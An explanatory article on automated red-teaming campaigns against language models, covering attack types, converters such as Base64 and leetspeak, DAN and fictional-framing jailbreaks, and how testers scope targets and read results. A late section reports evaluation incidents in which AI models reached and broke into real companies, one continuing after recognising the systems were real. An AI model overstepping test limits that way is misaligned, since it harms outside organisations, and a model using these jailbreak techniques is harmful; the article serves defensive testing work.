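# Automated red-teaming campaigns against large language models and the combination of attack types

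## What a red-teaming campaign is

A red-teaming campaign is a named set of attacks that a tester configures once, runs against a large language model or an application built on one, and reports on as a whole. Each attack is an attempt to produce a result the operator has prohibited, such as instructions for a crime or another customer's records. Companies that deploy chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run campaigns to find these failures before an outsider does, and run them again after a fix. The term is more common in commercial testing tools and older security practice than in machine-learning research, and people use it to mean different things.

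### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next, fragment by fragment. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to act as an assistant, which includes declining some requests (safety refusals). The model learns this tendency from examples and no separate rule in the program enforces it, so the wording of a request can decide whether the model refuses or answers. Chance also plays a part, because the program normally draws each fragment from a probability distribution. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a walkthrough from a security consultancy, notes that a prompt that fails several times may therefore succeed on the next try.

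An operator usually gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and often adds filters that inspect its input or output. A campaign's target is the model, application or agent under attack, together with any such prompt and filters.

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's refusals. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, describe it as removing or circumventing restricted modes of operation. One common kind puts the forbidden request inside a story. Prompt injection, in the narrower sense, exploits the fact that a model receives its operator's instructions and other people's text through the same channel, so a sentence in an e-mail or on a web page can act as a command. CalypsoAI, which sells testing software, defines prompt injection more broadly, as input that manipulates the model's behaviour or bypasses intended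 controls. Under that definition most jailbreaks are also prompt injections, so tools that use different definitions may classify the same attack differently.

### Red-teaming, by hand and by program

The term red-teaming comes from war games, in which a red team plays the opponent and a blue team defends. Information security borrowed the practice, and machine learning then borrowed it from information security. When Inie and colleagues began studying how people tried to break language models, hardly any company had a formal team for it. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those who posted most about breaking chatbots and asking each of them for further names. The group included penetration testers, professors, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. From these interviews, the researchers defined red-teaming a language model as a limit-seeking,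 non-malicious and manual activity. It also relies on a team effort, since people reuse each other's tricks, and on what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, a readiness to try things without a theory of why they work.

The description of red-teaming as "manual" comes from interviews with enthusiasts in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the sampling favoured people who broke models in public, one conversation at a time. Researchers had already begun to automate the work. *Automated adversarial red-teaming for evaluating robustness in LLM-based recommender systems* summarises how this research developed in its literature review. Perez and colleagues had one language model write test cases for another. Chao and colleagues later built PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each reply, and Mazeika and colleagues collected such methods in HarmBench, a standard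 framework for testing attacks and defences.

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which builds on the interview study, keeps the view that red teaming is manual and limits automation to reusing attacks that people have discovered. When a person finds an exploit, the company stores it in garak, its open-source testing kit, so that developers can replay it against other models. This account fits a library of stored prompts well, but it fits a program such as PAIR less well, because PAIR writes new prompts. Even with PAIR, though, a person chooses the goal and must interpret the results.

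NVIDIA also distinguishes two kinds of red-teaming, which one campaign may combine. Security red-teaming tests the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the model or the system that contains it. Content red-teaming looks for outputs that break a stated or implied standard of behaviour, such as bigoted text or a promise the company never meant to make.

### F5's definition and its attack types

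*Getting started with Inference Red-Team*, a guide from the networking and security company F5, has the most explicit definition of a campaign. It defines the term as a collection of attacks that the user configures and directs at a language model. The guide lists four types of attack, which the user can combine in any way.

Signature attacks replay known prompts from a library that F5's data scientists select, evaluate and update every month. Operational attacks are traditional application-security tests adapted to a service that runs a model. One example is fuzzing, which floods the service with odd or random input. In F5's "Agentic Warfare" attacks, an attacker model starts from a malicious goal, or "intent", and uses each reply to write its next prompt. Agent attack prompts also start from a goal that the user supplies, but the attacker model writes single prompts instead of holding a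 conversation.

The list of attack types varies between documents. F5's *Glossary* calls Agentic Warfare "agentic resistance". An F5 solution guide lists three types and leaves out agent attack prompts. CalypsoAI's support pages list four, but one is a class of "standard attacks" that F5's guide does not include. The differences in how the attacks work are more consistent than the names. A signature attack uses text prepared before the campaign starts. An operational attack tests the service as a piece of software. An adaptive attack, the general term for agentic resistance, chooses its next step based on the target's last answer. Agent attack prompts fall between signature and adaptive attacks because their wording is new, but F5's definition does not require a prompt to depend on an earlier reply.

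### From campaign to report

F5's worked example is a campaign of five attacks, three signature and two operational. The user writes a short Python script that gives the campaign a name, an optional description and a list of attacks. Every attack on the list has a technique, which fixes its type, and a vector, which names the particular attack within the type. The signature vectors in the example are these:

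- DAN ("do anything now"), which aims to make the model ignore its safety guidelines
- conditional context change, in which a conditional instruction alters the context of the prompt
- fictional context change, which sets the request inside a story

The operational vectors are fuzzing and TLS. The TLS test compares the encryption settings of the connection with a configuration that Mozilla recommends.

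Each signature attack in the example also has a converter, which changes a prompt's form but not its content. The converter for DAN uses Base64, which encodes binary data as plain characters. The one for the conditional prompt uses a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, and the one for the fictional prompt uses leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The operational attacks have no converters.

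When the server accepts the script, it returns the campaign with an identifier and a few more fields, including severity and pack. Severity is how serious the attack would be if it succeeded. All five attacks have severity 1, the jailbreaks and the encryption check alike, so the value looks more like a default than an assessment. The pack is "2025-06" for the signature attacks and is missing from the operational ones. F5 does not explain this field there, but the date and the monthly updates suggest that it identifies a release of the attack library.

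The campaign sends no prompts until the user starts a campaign run, which is a single named execution of the campaign against one or more targets, which F5 calls providers. A campaign run consists of attack runs. Each attack run pairs one attack with one provider and has an event log, a progress figure, an error count and a list of results.

An attack run can be much larger than its single line in the script would lead one to expect. F5's *Running the All Attacks campaign* shows the record of a ready-made campaign against one provider, with seven signature attacks, two operational attacks and a combined total of 10,945. TLS accounts for 1 of these and fuzzing for 192. The signature attacks make up the other 10,752, from 329 for persuasive prompts to 2,758 for refusal suppression (prompts worded to make a refusal less likely). F5 does not define the total, but the numbers give a strong hint.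 All seven signature totals are multiples of seven, and each of these attacks lists six converters. That fits a library of 1,536 prompts, each of which goes out once as written and once through every converter:

$$1{,}536 \times (1 + 6) = 10{,}752$$

One "attack" on a campaign's list can stand for hundreds or thousands of attempts. An attempt is a single trial against the target, either one prompt or, if the attack has several turns, one whole conversation.

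In the same record, a reader needs the technique as well as the vector's name to tell which attack ran. The record lists "Crescendo" as a signature attack, but the getting-started guide uses the name for a multi-turn attack that escalates from harmless requests to the forbidden one. CalypsoAI's support page describes a single-turn crescendo that puts the whole escalation into one prompt, and this is probably the signature version.

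The last object is the report, which gathers the results of one run. In F5's *Lab 3*, a training exercise, the student opens a finished report containing an overall score and the raw data, which lists every prompt sent to the target and can be filtered to show the successful ones. The exercise uses a finished run because a live one takes between 30 minutes and several hours and costs money in model usage. According to F5's *Manage campaigns*, a report may fail if 20% or more of its prompts ended in an error such as an expired key, a timeout or a server fault. A report with fewer errors can still go through, and an attempt that never reached the model could be miscounted as a successful defence even though it tested nothing.

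### Why testers treat the attacks as a set

The campaign stores the attacks separately from the target, so a tester can run the same list against two models, or against one application before and after a change. A difference in the results then has fewer possible causes. F5 (2026) gives the need to repeat tests as a main reason for automating them, because the application's code keeps changing and people cannot redo the whole test by hand after every change.

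A campaign's list of attacks can change between runs. F5 lets users edit the name, description and attacks of a saved campaign, so two runs with the same campaign identifier may have used different attacks. Each run stores its own copy of every attack, including its pack, and that copy is better evidence of what was sent. The success check can also change. This is the rule, program or judge (a language model that grades the answers) that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and F5's sample campaign has no field for it. If a vendor revises its check between two runs, the success rates may shift even if the attacks and the target stay the same.

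The other reason to treat attacks as a set is that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. According to NVIDIA, one successful attack shows that a model can fail, but a perfect score on known prompts does not show that it is secure, since its developer may have patched it or trained it against exactly those prompts.

In a small demonstration, the consultancy NVISO built a chatbot with three tools, one of which fetched company documents. It relied on the model alone to keep ordinary users away from restricted documents, with no access checks in code. Promptfoo, a testing tool, then sent requests designed to get the model to use its tools without authorisation. With plain prompts, the chatbot passed 93.33% of the test cases, but a manual review found a successful attack that the automated judge had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. With a strategy that revises a prompt over several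 tries, the corrected pass rate was 73.3%. These percentages are consistent with 15 test cases, which would mean two successful attacks with plain prompts and four with revised ones, too few to rank the methods. Still, a tester who had stopped at the first automated result would have reported only one.

### Older uses of the word

Software testers used the term "campaign" before anyone red-teamed chatbots. Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that feeds random characters to another program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines a fuzz campaign as a specific execution of a fuzzer on a given program with a given security policy. F5's nearest equivalent to this event is the campaign run. The saved item that F5 calls a campaign is closer to the survey's fuzz configuration, the parameter values that control the fuzzer.

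Other fuzzing terms have counterparts in red-teaming too. The survey's "bug oracle", a program that determines whether an execution violated the security policy, is a success check. Its "fuzz run" is the execution of the program on one test case, so it corresponds to a single attempt, and readers who move between the two literatures may misread the term. The analogy is weaker for the security policy. Early fuzzers had a simple policy to check because they only tested whether the program crashed. A harmful answer gives no such clear signal, so somebody has to write down what counts as harmful before a check can look for it.

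Manès and colleagues also describe a general fuzzing algorithm. The fuzzer picks a configuration, generates inputs, runs the program on them while the oracle monitors it, updates its configurations based on the results, and determines whether to continue. Some fuzzers skip the update, as does a signature attack, but an adaptive attack depends on it.

*FuzzSplore* (2021) uses "campaign" more loosely, to mean running one or more fuzzers over a long period or even continuously. The researcher watches the campaign and may drop fuzzers that find little, giving their computing power to the others. Changing the campaign as it runs makes it better for discovery than F5's saved list, but worse for comparison.

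In threat intelligence, a campaign is the work of a real adversary rather than a test commissioned by a defender. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, uses the term for intrusions that share targets and aims over some period. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an example from an analysis by Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks. An operator sent an AI agent one instruction over Telegram. When the agent got stuck on its target, it surveyed ten product families and picked a new target without further instructions. The two senses overlap when testers imitate known attackers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) treats ATT&CK and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI systems, as taxonomies of adversarial behaviour, and PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, as an engine that can carry out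 that behaviour.

### The same unit in other tools

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, PyRIT has no direct equivalent of F5's saved campaign. Users write a script to combine its components: datasets hold the attack inputs, orchestrators run the attack logic, and scoring engines grade the answers. The Alliance notes that PyRIT has no official curated library of attacks, so users who want signature attacks must supply them. Garak, by contrast, comes with its own attacks, called probes, and reports on more than 120 categories of vulnerability. Promptfoo divides an attack into a plugin, which produces malicious payloads for one vulnerability, and a strategy, which determines how to deliver them.

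| Part | F5 | PyRIT | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of attacks | campaign | the user's script and its configuration | the probes chosen for a run | plugins and strategies in a configuration |
| Goal | intent, or part of the stored prompt | dataset | part of the probe | plugin |
| Way of attacking | technique and vector | orchestrator | probe | strategy |
| Change of form | converter | converter | buff | strategy, such as leetspeak |
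| Target | provider | target | generator | target |
| Success check | no field in the sample campaign | scoring engine | detector | grader |
| Record | report with a score and all prompts | logs for export, no formal report | report by category | web page of passes and failures, with the grader's reasons |

The rows match only roughly. Promptfoo classifies both leetspeak and an iterative attack as strategies, while F5 would call leetspeak a converter and the iterative attack a vector. Twenty strategies in one tool are therefore not the same amount of testing as twenty vectors in another, and a buyer learns little by comparing the counts.

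### Benchmarks, scans and penetration tests

Red-teaming campaigns are most similar to benchmarks. Both send a fixed set of prompts and produce a score, but benchmark designers choose prompts to rank many models on common terms. A campaign's owner chooses attacks for a particular system and can add goals that matter only to them, such as F5's example of obtaining the salary of a named employee in accounting. But someone who runs a signature-only campaign unchanged on several models is benchmarking them, and faces the problem NVIDIA describes, that developers can prepare a model for prompts they already know.

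In ordinary software security, a vulnerability scan looks for known flaws such as an outdated component or a weak setting. F5's TLS test is a scan in this sense, but Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* uses "scan" for much the same unit that F5 calls a campaign run. Palo Alto Networks' tool sends each attack prompt several times, to allow for chance in the answers, and counts a prompt that succeeds repeatedly as one success. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* dismisses standard AI vulnerability scans as a baseline that only scratches the surface, though F5 sells the alternative. A product's label doesn't show how thoroughly it tests a model. Whether it includes adaptive attacks, and how many attempts it gives them, matters more.

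In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission, usually over a few days or weeks. They follow whatever opening they find and may combine several small weaknesses in a way that nobody had listed in advance. An automated campaign lacks most of that freedom but is easier to repeat. The AWS Marketplace listing for red-team reports prices them per campaign and mentions teams that test monthly and others that test daily in their development pipelines, a rate no team of specialists matches. People still work before and after the automated part. In CalypsoAI's account, scoping and preparation come before execution, and debriefing and a retest of the fixes come after it. NVIDIA maintains the scanner garak but still has human red teams check its models and infrastructure before a release for vulnerabilities that other checks missed.

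## Setting the target, the limits and the permissions

A campaign's results depend on decisions the tester makes before choosing any attacks. For example, the same prompts can have a low success rate against a shop's finished assistant and a high one against the model inside it, and both figures can be correct.

### One prompt at four layers

A campaign against an online shop's customer-service assistant can target the bare model that the shop rents from a provider, or the model together with the shop's system prompt and filters. It can also target the whole application, which looks up help pages and order records, or an agent version that can change orders and pay refunds. One prompt in the campaign might come from a user who claims to be a shift supervisor and asks for the delivery address on somebody else's order.

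Against the bare model, this prompt tests only whether the model goes along with an unproven claim of authority. The model has no order records, so it would have to invent any address it gave. A judge that sees only the text might still record the invented address as a leak. Even a test of the bare model may include filters that the provider runs on its own servers and the shop cannot switch off.

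With the shop's filters in place, the prompt also tests whether the input filter recognises the request and whether the output filter catches an address in the reply. If the input filter blocks the prompt, the tester learns nothing about how the model would have answered. Converters can make a large difference at this layer, because a filter may miss a Base64-encoded request that the model can decode.

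The whole application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents or records and adds them to the model's input, so an address in the output can be real. Whether the application leaks that address depends largely on ordinary code. If the lookup returns only the logged-in customer's own orders, even a prompt that fully succeeds against the model can't obtain another customer's address. NVISO's demonstration chatbot had no such check. Retrieval also lets attackers inject prompts through text that the application will later fetch, such as a product review.

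An agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. The agent might refuse a request after changing the delivery address, or announce a refund that it never paid, so the success check has to look at the order database. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), OWASP warns buyers about vendors who examine only the model's output and ignore its tool calls. OWASP also expects tests to carry state from one session to the next, because an attacker can plant an instruction in an agent's memory that takes effect later.

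OWASP keeps separate lists of top risks for the model as a component of an application and the model as an actor with tools and memory. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leads advise developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". On that view, the shop should focus most on the application or the agent, where a fooled model can do damage.

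Testing the bare model is still useful when the shop is choosing between models or tracing a fault. If the bare model complies with a request for dangerous instructions and the finished assistant blocks it, the filter may be the only protection, and the shop should know that before anyone loosens the filter.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work differently, into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. The shop example has no separate infrastructure layer because the servers and connections lie underneath all four of its layers.

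### The assumed attacker

A result also depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team includes the actor in its description of an attack, along with the system and the techniques.

An outsider knows only what the assistant reveals in its replies, while a former employee may know the system prompt and the names of the tools. Giving testers this information saves them from having to discover it, but the results then apply to a better-informed attacker. Assuming such an attacker is often safer. OWASP's 2026 list still includes the exposure of hidden context, a category it broadened from system prompt leakage, so a defence that depends on keeping the system prompt secret is fragile.

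The attacker's access to the system matters as much as their knowledge. A customer can type into the chat window, a supplier may be able to edit product descriptions, and anyone can send the shop an e-mail. If the assistant accepts images or audio, an attacker can hide instructions in them too. A campaign that sends every prompt through the chat window tests none of the other routes. The tester also has to choose what rights the attacker's account has, because one serious failure is an agent calling an administrator's tool for an ordinary user.

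The number of attempts can change the result dramatically. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.01)^k$$

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of a prompt will often resist a similar one, but persistence still helps the attacker. Locking an account after five refusals therefore gives a shop real protection, as long as opening another account takes some effort.

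The shop's abuse controls may also block the test account early, because a normal customer doesn't send thousands of prompts. The remaining attempts then never reach the model and should not count as refusals. If the shop exempts the account from blocking, the campaign measures what an attacker could do if never blocked. A tester can run the campaign once with blocking and once without, as long as they label each run in the report.

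### Goals with a visible result

A goal should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether an attack had achieved it. "Obtain the delivery address stored for test customer B while logged in as test customer A" is a better goal than "make the assistant leak customer data". The tester can give B's address a street name that appears nowhere else, so that a text search for the name detects a real leak without matching an invented address. The search must also cover encoded or translated replies if the attacks ask for them. If the goal is to obtain a refund, the tester can check for a new entry in the payments table.

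Goals about content are harder to define. The shop might not want its assistant to make promises on its behalf, but a planted street name can't help test for that. The tester has to write a rule, for example that the assistant must never commit the shop to a price below the listed one, and give the judge examples of replies that break the rule and replies that follow it. How far to trust the judge's verdicts is a separate problem.

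A goal should also list the systems and accounts an attack may use. This limit matters little when the target can only produce text, but it can be the most important part of the plan when the target is an agent.

### The phases of the OWASP manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026, sets out a method for the whole exercise in eight phases, from planning to remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase when OWASP released a draft for comment in July. The middle column below follows that description of the draft, so the published manual may differ in detail. The last column shows where a campaign fits in.

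| Phase | Work in the phase | Place of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Set objectives, assemble the team, agree rules of engagement | The tester fixes the target, the goals and the limits |
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target's design and defences, for instance by inferring the model family from its refusals | The findings guide the choice of attacks |
| Surface mapping | Chart entry points, data flows and guardrails, then match them with known threats | The tester drafts the list of attacks |
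| Exploitation | Carry out attacks such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning | The campaign run |
| Persistence and escalation | See whether a compromise outlasts the session or gains further powers | Part of the run only if the attacks carry state between sessions |
| Impact assessment | Work out which data leaked, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is | People study the successful attempts |
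| Reporting | Calculate reproducible measures such as attack success rate and false-positive rate | The campaign's report supplies the counts |
| Remediation | Pair each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, and turn successful attacks into regression tests | The tester repeats the campaign after the fix |

Most of a campaign therefore belongs to the fourth phase. A tester who opens a tool and starts its ready-made campaign has skipped the first three and let the vendor decide which risks matter to the assistant's owner. Other guidance follows a similar order. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* places setting objectives, understanding the system and listing threats before designing attack scenarios. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* separates planning and preparation from the attacks, and its preparation covers the test environment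 and an escalation flow (whom to tell, and in what order, when something goes wrong).

### Permission to attack

The shop can authorise an attack on its own assistant, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the model provider, the hosting company or the payment service behind the assistant. A provider's terms may prohibit requests for harmful content or attempts to get past its safeguards, perhaps with exceptions for approved tests. The tester should get written agreement on what is allowed before the first run. If the provider suspends the shop's account during a campaign and the live assistant uses the same account, customers lose the service too. A separate test account reduces that risk.

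Rate limits cap the number of requests an account may send in a given time. At 60 requests a minute, F5's ready-made campaign of 10,945 attacks would take just over three hours, not counting calls to a judge. Requests over the limit return errors instead of answers. Raising the limit for the test solves this but removes a defence that a real attacker would face. Load tests also need a higher limit, and testers should tell the operations team, the hosting company and the model provider about them in advance, because unusual traffic can look like a real attack and may slow the service for other customers.

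Invented customer records are safer to use than real ones and make leaks easier to check. If an attack reaches real records, the report will contain a copy of whatever leaked, and the company that hosts the judge may also receive a copy. The tester should decide beforehand who can read the report and when to delete it.

All of this favours a staging environment, a copy of the application that customers do not use. But staging may run an older model, lack one of the filters or hold so little data that retrieval behaves differently, so a good result there may not hold in production. A reasonable compromise is to use staging for any test that could alter records or overload the service, then repeat a small set of harmless attacks in production with test accounts.

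### Tests that reached real organisations

A staging environment protects outsiders only if the target cannot reach them. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed cases in which their models had broken into real organisations during tests. These were cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems, so the model was the attacker and a simulated network was its intended target. In a prompt campaign the model is the target, but a campaign against an agent with tools can fail in the same way, because a successful attack makes the agent do something it should not.

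Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in which Claude models had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was in fact open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The flag made success easy to check, but the prompt set no limits on where the model could look for it.

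Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, across three incidents. In four of those runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident involving the same evaluation partner and misconfiguration.

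Meta's case appears similar. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. Meta has not confirmed a further claim that the model altered that company's internal environment.

Google's incident also took place at Irregular, in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the Gemini model guessed a password at a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and used credentials from public repositories to enter other systems. In TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Irregular says this was the same issue the other developers reported.

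Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its adherence to its developers' intentions). The open connection and the false statement in the prompt support that reading, but the model's behaviour mattered too. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. The research model stopped once it reached that conclusion, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Both had already entered systems outside the test by then, so a tester can't rely on an agent's judgement to keep a test within bounds.

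Anthropic thinks that a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the internet access. That would be an easy improvement, but the prompt had already contained a false statement about the network and nobody noticed. Anthropic also says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It could not have relied on the victims to raise the alarm, because neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had detected the intrusion.

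Complete isolation is not always possible. Irregular argues, in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, that a full test of a model's cyber skills requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took unauthorised actions online. Models can also escape from a closed environment, as OpenAI's did in July by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

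The precautions for the shop's assistant are more modest. The tester can replace the payment and e-mail tools with stand-ins that record each call without carrying it out, and block all outgoing connections except those the test needs. Fictional companies can use domain names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so no real company will have the same one. Before the first run, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the connection fails.

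## Replaying known attacks from a library (signature attacks)

Once the tester has decided on the target and its limits, the simplest option is to replay signature attacks, which are stored prompts that have already worked against other models.

In a red-teaming campaign, a signature is the attack itself. This is confusing for anyone who comes from ordinary security work, because in virus scanning and intrusion detection a signature is the pattern a defender looks for, such as a sequence of bytes from a known virus. F5's *Attack signatures*, part of the manual for its web firewall, likewise defines them as rules or patterns that identify attacks on a web application.

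This affects how long a signature is worth keeping. According to F5's *Attack Signatures*, the list for its cloud firewall, every update contains all earlier signatures as well as the new ones. Keeping an old pattern uses few of a defender's resources, and the pattern still catches attackers with old tools. In a red-teaming campaign, however, each old prompt requires a call to the target on every run, and often a call to a judge too, so somebody has to decide which prompts are still worth sending.

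### How a prompt gets into a pack

*SoK* (2025; short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research) introduces JailbreakDB, a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Each prompt has labels for its source and tactic. Sending the whole collection once at 60 requests a minute would take more than five days, and many of the prompts would probably fail against any current model.

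A library therefore needs testing before use. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks used to train models to resist jailbreaks. The researchers started with one ready-made role-play prompt for each of 200 harmful behaviours in HarmBench. Some of these prompts failed even against models without the new defence, so the researchers had an attacker model write replacements until more than 90% of the behaviours used in training had a working attack. If they had tested the defence with the original set, the prompts that already failed without it would have counted as successful defences.

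CalypsoAI's *Agentic Signature Attack Packs* (2025) describes a similar process for the company's monthly packs. An AI agent researches new techniques, generates prompts, tests them against real models and packages only the most effective ones. CalypsoAI calls this process fully automated, while F5's guide says its data science team selects and evaluates the attacks. Neither source states how many times a prompt must succeed, or on which models, before it enters a pack.

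That number matters because models' answers are partly random. Suppose the agent tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each has a 10% chance of success. About 100 will work, and the agent packages those. When a customer sends these 100 prompts to the same model, only about 10 will work again. The pack seems 90% less effective, although neither the prompts nor the model changed. Trying each candidate several times before selecting it reduces this effect.

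The vendor then labels each selected prompt by vector and releases the pack with a date. New research can reach a library quickly. F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes a jailbreak whose inventors wrote 40 cyberpunk stories, each with a harmful procedure in its plot, and asked models to analyse the narrative's structure. F5 added the attack to its signature suite in July. The attack suits a library well because each attempt is one story and one instruction, with no follow-up.

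### From stored text to a scored attempt

A library can store complete prompts, or templates with a gap for the goal. With a template, the tool inserts the goal, applies any converter, sends the result once and passes the reply to the success check. Since no attempt depends on another, the tool can send the prompts in any order or in parallel.

A few templates can produce many attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied six fixed disguises to each of 7,826 harmful goals, for 46,956 attempts against each model. The disguises included Base64, ciphers, a DAN-style role and an encyclopedia-article framing.

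Fictional context change, one of the vectors in F5's sample campaign, places a request in a fictional setting such as a film plot, a game or a story. The request is then about what a character does, but an accurate answer can contain the same details as direct instructions. The model has to detect when the detail goes beyond what the story needs, because banning fiction would also block the many users who want help with a thriller.

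Conditional context change is more abstract and relies on a conditional instruction. F5 doesn't explain why it works, but it's probably because each part of the prompt looks harmless by itself, so a filter that checks for forbidden requests may find none.

Testers can add converters to either vector, mainly to find out whether a defence depends on the surface form of the text. For a converted attack to succeed, the filter must miss the request, and the model must decode it and then comply. If the attack fails because the model couldn't decode the request, the result isn't evidence that the defence works.

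For this reason, a tester should also send the plain version of each prompt, as F5's ready-made campaign appears to do. If both versions succeed, the converter was unnecessary. If only the converted version succeeds, the filter or the model's refusals probably rely on recognising ordinary wording. Each extra converter also adds a full set of attempts, which counts against the campaign's budget.

### What replaying is good for

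Fixed attacks take little compute because no second model has to write them. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey with its own experiments, measured the average number of tokens that each of 13 attacks used against Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. CodeAttacker, a fixed template that presents the request as a coding task, used about 890 tokens, while PAIR, an adaptive attack, used about 74,000, more than 80 times as many. CalypsoAI claimed in the launch announcement for its testing product that customers could run the entire library of more than 22,000 attacks in as little as three hours.

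Signature attacks are also repeatable. When an attacker model writes the prompts, two runs against the same target send different text. A stored pack sends the same text every time, so any variation in the results comes from the target or the success check. Running the same pack every week is therefore an inexpensive way for a company to detect unannounced changes to a model. CalypsoAI reports that providers of popular models regularly update them "under the hood".

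Comparisons between versions are more reliable for totals than for single prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) takes the prompts that break one model at least nine times in ten and calculates the share that break a second model just as reliably. This share, called the carry-over rate, fell most over 3,211 prompts when the second model had a different base model (the general model from which developers train the finished one). A different recipe for the training data lowered it by a further 0.022. As the title indicates, even models with the same training can break on different prompts.

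If version 1 of an assistant fails on a prompt and version 2 resists it, the developer may not have fixed anything. A tester should compare the two versions' attack success rates across the whole vector and also count the prompts that version 1 resisted but version 2 failed on.

A pass on an attack pack shows only that the target, as configured, resisted those texts on the test date. A model can also pass because of limited ability rather than resistance. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 60 harmful questions with 11 jailbreak methods and replayed the resulting 660 attacks against 12 GPT and Llama models. Smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow the more complicated prompts and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers.

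The same thing may have happened in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which tested 73 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, research papers and similar sources on small open models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters completed 52 replies, and the researchers classed 36 of them as vulnerable. The version with 1 billion parameters completed 42, of which only 7 were vulnerable. It would be risky to conclude that the smaller model is safer, because it timed out on the other 31 prompts and those timeouts should not count as refusals.

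### Why fixed attacks age

As NVIDIA warned, developers can train a model against attacks that are already public. For example, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) disguised harmful instructions from HarmBench in several ways, such as adding a role-play or hiding them in a long list of harmless requests. The researchers kept the cases in which a model refused the plain instruction but answered the disguised one. They used the resulting 830 to 1,330 examples to train the model to treat both versions alike.

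That is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes a pack with the same disguises a weaker test. Results from the pack can't show whether the model learned something general about disguised requests or mainly learned these disguises. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, warns that developers can raise scores without improving robustness by training against open prompts and optimising against open judges. MLCommons therefore publishes its methods, categories and results but restricts access to material that would help attackers.

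A vendor's private pack also has some of this protection, but every run sends the prompts to the target, and the company that hosts the model may be able to log them.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s were obsolete within two years, yet people used them for more than a decade. The paper also hypothesizes that a model could improve on a benchmark by learning its format, without seeing the test items. If this is right, keeping the prompts secret would not prevent such gains.

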